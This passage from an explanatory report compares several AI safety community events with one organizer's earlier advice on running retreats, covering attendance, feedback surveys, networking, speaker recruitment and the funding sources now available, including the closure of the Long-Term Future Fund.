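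The program was more conventional than AISER's. It had 14 talks and workshops, with separate afternoon tracks on technical research, governance and careers. More than 20 organizations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had booths at a lunchtime fair. The opening and closing sessions included short exercises in setting goals and reflecting on the day, much like AISER's morning sheets.

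More than 350 people applied. The organizers aimed for 40% of participants to have no experience in AI safety, and 36.5% of those who came were newcomers. Representatives of the organizations told the organizers that the balance was good.

Eighty-five people, or 34% of attendees, gave feedback, which implies that about 250 attended. They rated the day 4.63 out of 5 on average and reported about five new "meaningful connections" each. About 74% thought it at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 80% had decided on concrete next steps.

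These are excellent results, but two-thirds of the attendees didn't reply, and those who did were probably happier than the rest. The next steps were also only plans. AISER's organizers followed up after four months to ask what people had done, but the Zurich team has not published a similar follow-up.

Most of the problems in Zurich came from starting late. The organizers learned they had funding only a month before the event. They could plan the venue earlier, and use it mostly for free, only because they had a recognized student group at ETH. Another event in the same building made it harder for people to find their way around.

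The organizers also set up the event app too late to show attendees all its networking features, so attendees had more trouble finding the right people to talk to. Printed schedules were out of date by the day of the event, and sessions of different lengths were hard to move when a gap appeared. They invited journalists and politicians, but none took part.

For a first event, they suggest booking spare rooms and keeping a financial buffer of perhaps 20%. They had such a buffer only because the venue cost less than expected. They didn't publish the total cost or a ticket price, so their account is no more help than AISER's for drawing up a budget.

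### How the organizers' advice has held up

Two events in 2024 are also relevant to Wache's advice. The Virtual AI Safety Unconference ran online from 23 to 26 May, and its participants provided the sessions. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* reports 400 registrations but estimates that only 60 to 100 people took part in sessions.

The research organization FAR AI held a workshop in Vienna on 21 July 2024, just before a major machine learning conference. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* reports that 129 people took part and nearly 100 attended an unconference the next day.

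| Event | People | Format | New connections each | Replies to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISER, 2023 | 67 | Weekend unconference | 6.7 | Not published |
| Virtual unconference, 2024 | About 60 to 100 active | Four days online | 1.8 | 19 |
| Vienna workshop, 2024 | 129 | A day of talks, then an unconference | Not published | Not published |
| Zurich AI Safety Day, 2025 | More than 200 | One-day conference | About 5 | 85 |

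The organizers defined a connection differently at each event, so only large differences between the figures mean much. In Berlin it was someone you could ask for a small favor, in Zurich it was a "meaningful" contact, and online it was someone you planned to stay in touch with.

Wache wanted a larger retreat, and the Zurich applications show that an AI safety event in continental Europe can fill far more than 67 places. But the Zurich event was a one-day conference held two and a half years later, so it doesn't show that 150 people would come for a whole weekend.

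The larger crowd also didn't give each person more contacts, though it did produce more overall. The 85 people who replied in Zurich alone made about 425 connections, almost as many as the 449 that all 67 people in Berlin would have made at the average rate. The trouble with the app suggests that a larger retreat would need a better way for people to find each other, while someone at a guesthouse with 66 others can get by with asking around.

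Wache's advice to approach institutions directly has held up best. The Zurich team started with organizations they already knew and found that each acceptance made the next easier to get. FAR AI had 11 invited speakers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic. It probably helped that many researchers were coming to Vienna for the conference anyway. Horizon Omega wants to invite more senior researchers next time, as Wache also concluded after her retreat.

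The Zurich organizers also gave senior people good reasons to come. Representatives could meet possible recruits at the fair, and speakers could talk in a calmer setting at a brunch the next morning. Some representatives rated the day's value between that of an EAGx conference and the larger EA Global, and a few rated it above EA Global. This partly answers carmenmedina's doubts about what established people gain.

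But the Zurich and Vienna teams attracted senior people partly by giving them talks and booths, which brings back the divide between speakers and participants that Wache wanted to avoid. FAR AI followed a day of talks with an unconference, which seems a sensible compromise. It doesn't say how many of the invited speakers stayed for the second day, or whether junior people felt free to disagree with them.

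The later events support Wache's emphasis on one-to-ones. In Zurich, 67% of respondents chose them as one of the most meaningful parts of the day, ahead of informal connections (58%) and the fair (50%). The organizers don't mention reserving time for one-to-ones, though, so the responses show that people value private conversations but not whether those conversations need reserved time.

People also have to know whom to talk to. The online organizers built their own matchmaking system, but it worked poorly because they had not asked participants for enough information at registration. A retreat organizer could avoid this by asking a few more questions on the application form, such as what applicants are working on and what kind of person they hope to meet.

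Participants in the online event ran 40 sessions, which confirms that they can supply plenty of material for an unconference. The organizers recorded and published 23 talks and sessions. Of the 19 people who answered the survey, 12 found the event somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, four found it much better, two called it a game changer and one called it a waste of time.

They made few contacts, however. The organizers estimate 30 to 100 lasting connections in all, and the 19 respondents alone reported roughly 30. This fits Wache's view that meeting people takes less effort in person, although weak matchmaking may explain part of the difference.

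None of the later events clearly contradicts Wache's advice. The Zurich results come closest, because people there were very satisfied with a conventional program, so an organizer who dislikes unconferences can do well without one. But Wache never said that an event needs an unconference to go well. None of these events tested her claims about learning and speaking up.

Her advice to sell tickets and pay for better bedrooms remains untested. None of the three teams reports selling tickets. The Zurich and Vienna organizers don't mention providing beds, and the online event didn't need them. Someone planning a retreat would have to ask potential participants what they would pay.

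### Where the money would come from now

The LTFF, which paid for AISER, also gave the online unconference a grant, but the fund's income was uncertain. Between the follow-up survey and March 2024, Wache asked on the EA Forum whether the fund had told applicants about its decision to put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the grants it would otherwise have made. She had just talked to an applicant who knew nothing about it.

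The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to close it in August 2026. By then, many other funders were making grants for AI safety. The manager who announced the closure also mentioned more attractive uses of the managers' time, and legal and reputational difficulties with some of the more unusual grants. The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund.

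According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund accepts applications at any time and usually grants between $10,000 and $150,000. The LTFF's grants for the Prague summer school and the workshop in Japan were both within that range. The fund has a seed grant of around $1 million, enough for only six or seven grants of $150,000, and is trying to raise more.

It may be harder to get a grant for a retreat from the new fund than it was from the LTFF. EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to find and develop people, and that its greatest need is new organizations that could employ them. Field-building still qualifies, but it might help an applicant to explain how a retreat would help people find co-founders. The fund also prefers new projects, so a first retreat would be a better fit than the fifth in an annual series.

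Another option is Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders choose projects together. It expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Individuals and groups outside the US can apply. But Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, another fund for reducing catastrophic risks, is also closing.

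Europe's organizers still combine funding from several sources. *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, posted on the crowdfunding site Manifund, describes plans for a policy event with about 230 people. The event's organizer had support from BlueDot Impact and another foundation and was seeking more through Manifund, but nobody there had yet offered any.

Retreat organizers should apply for funding well before booking a guesthouse. The Zurich team managed with a month's notice because they had a university building nearby. The Transformative AI Fund hopes to reply quickly but has warned applicants to expect slower replies in its first few months.
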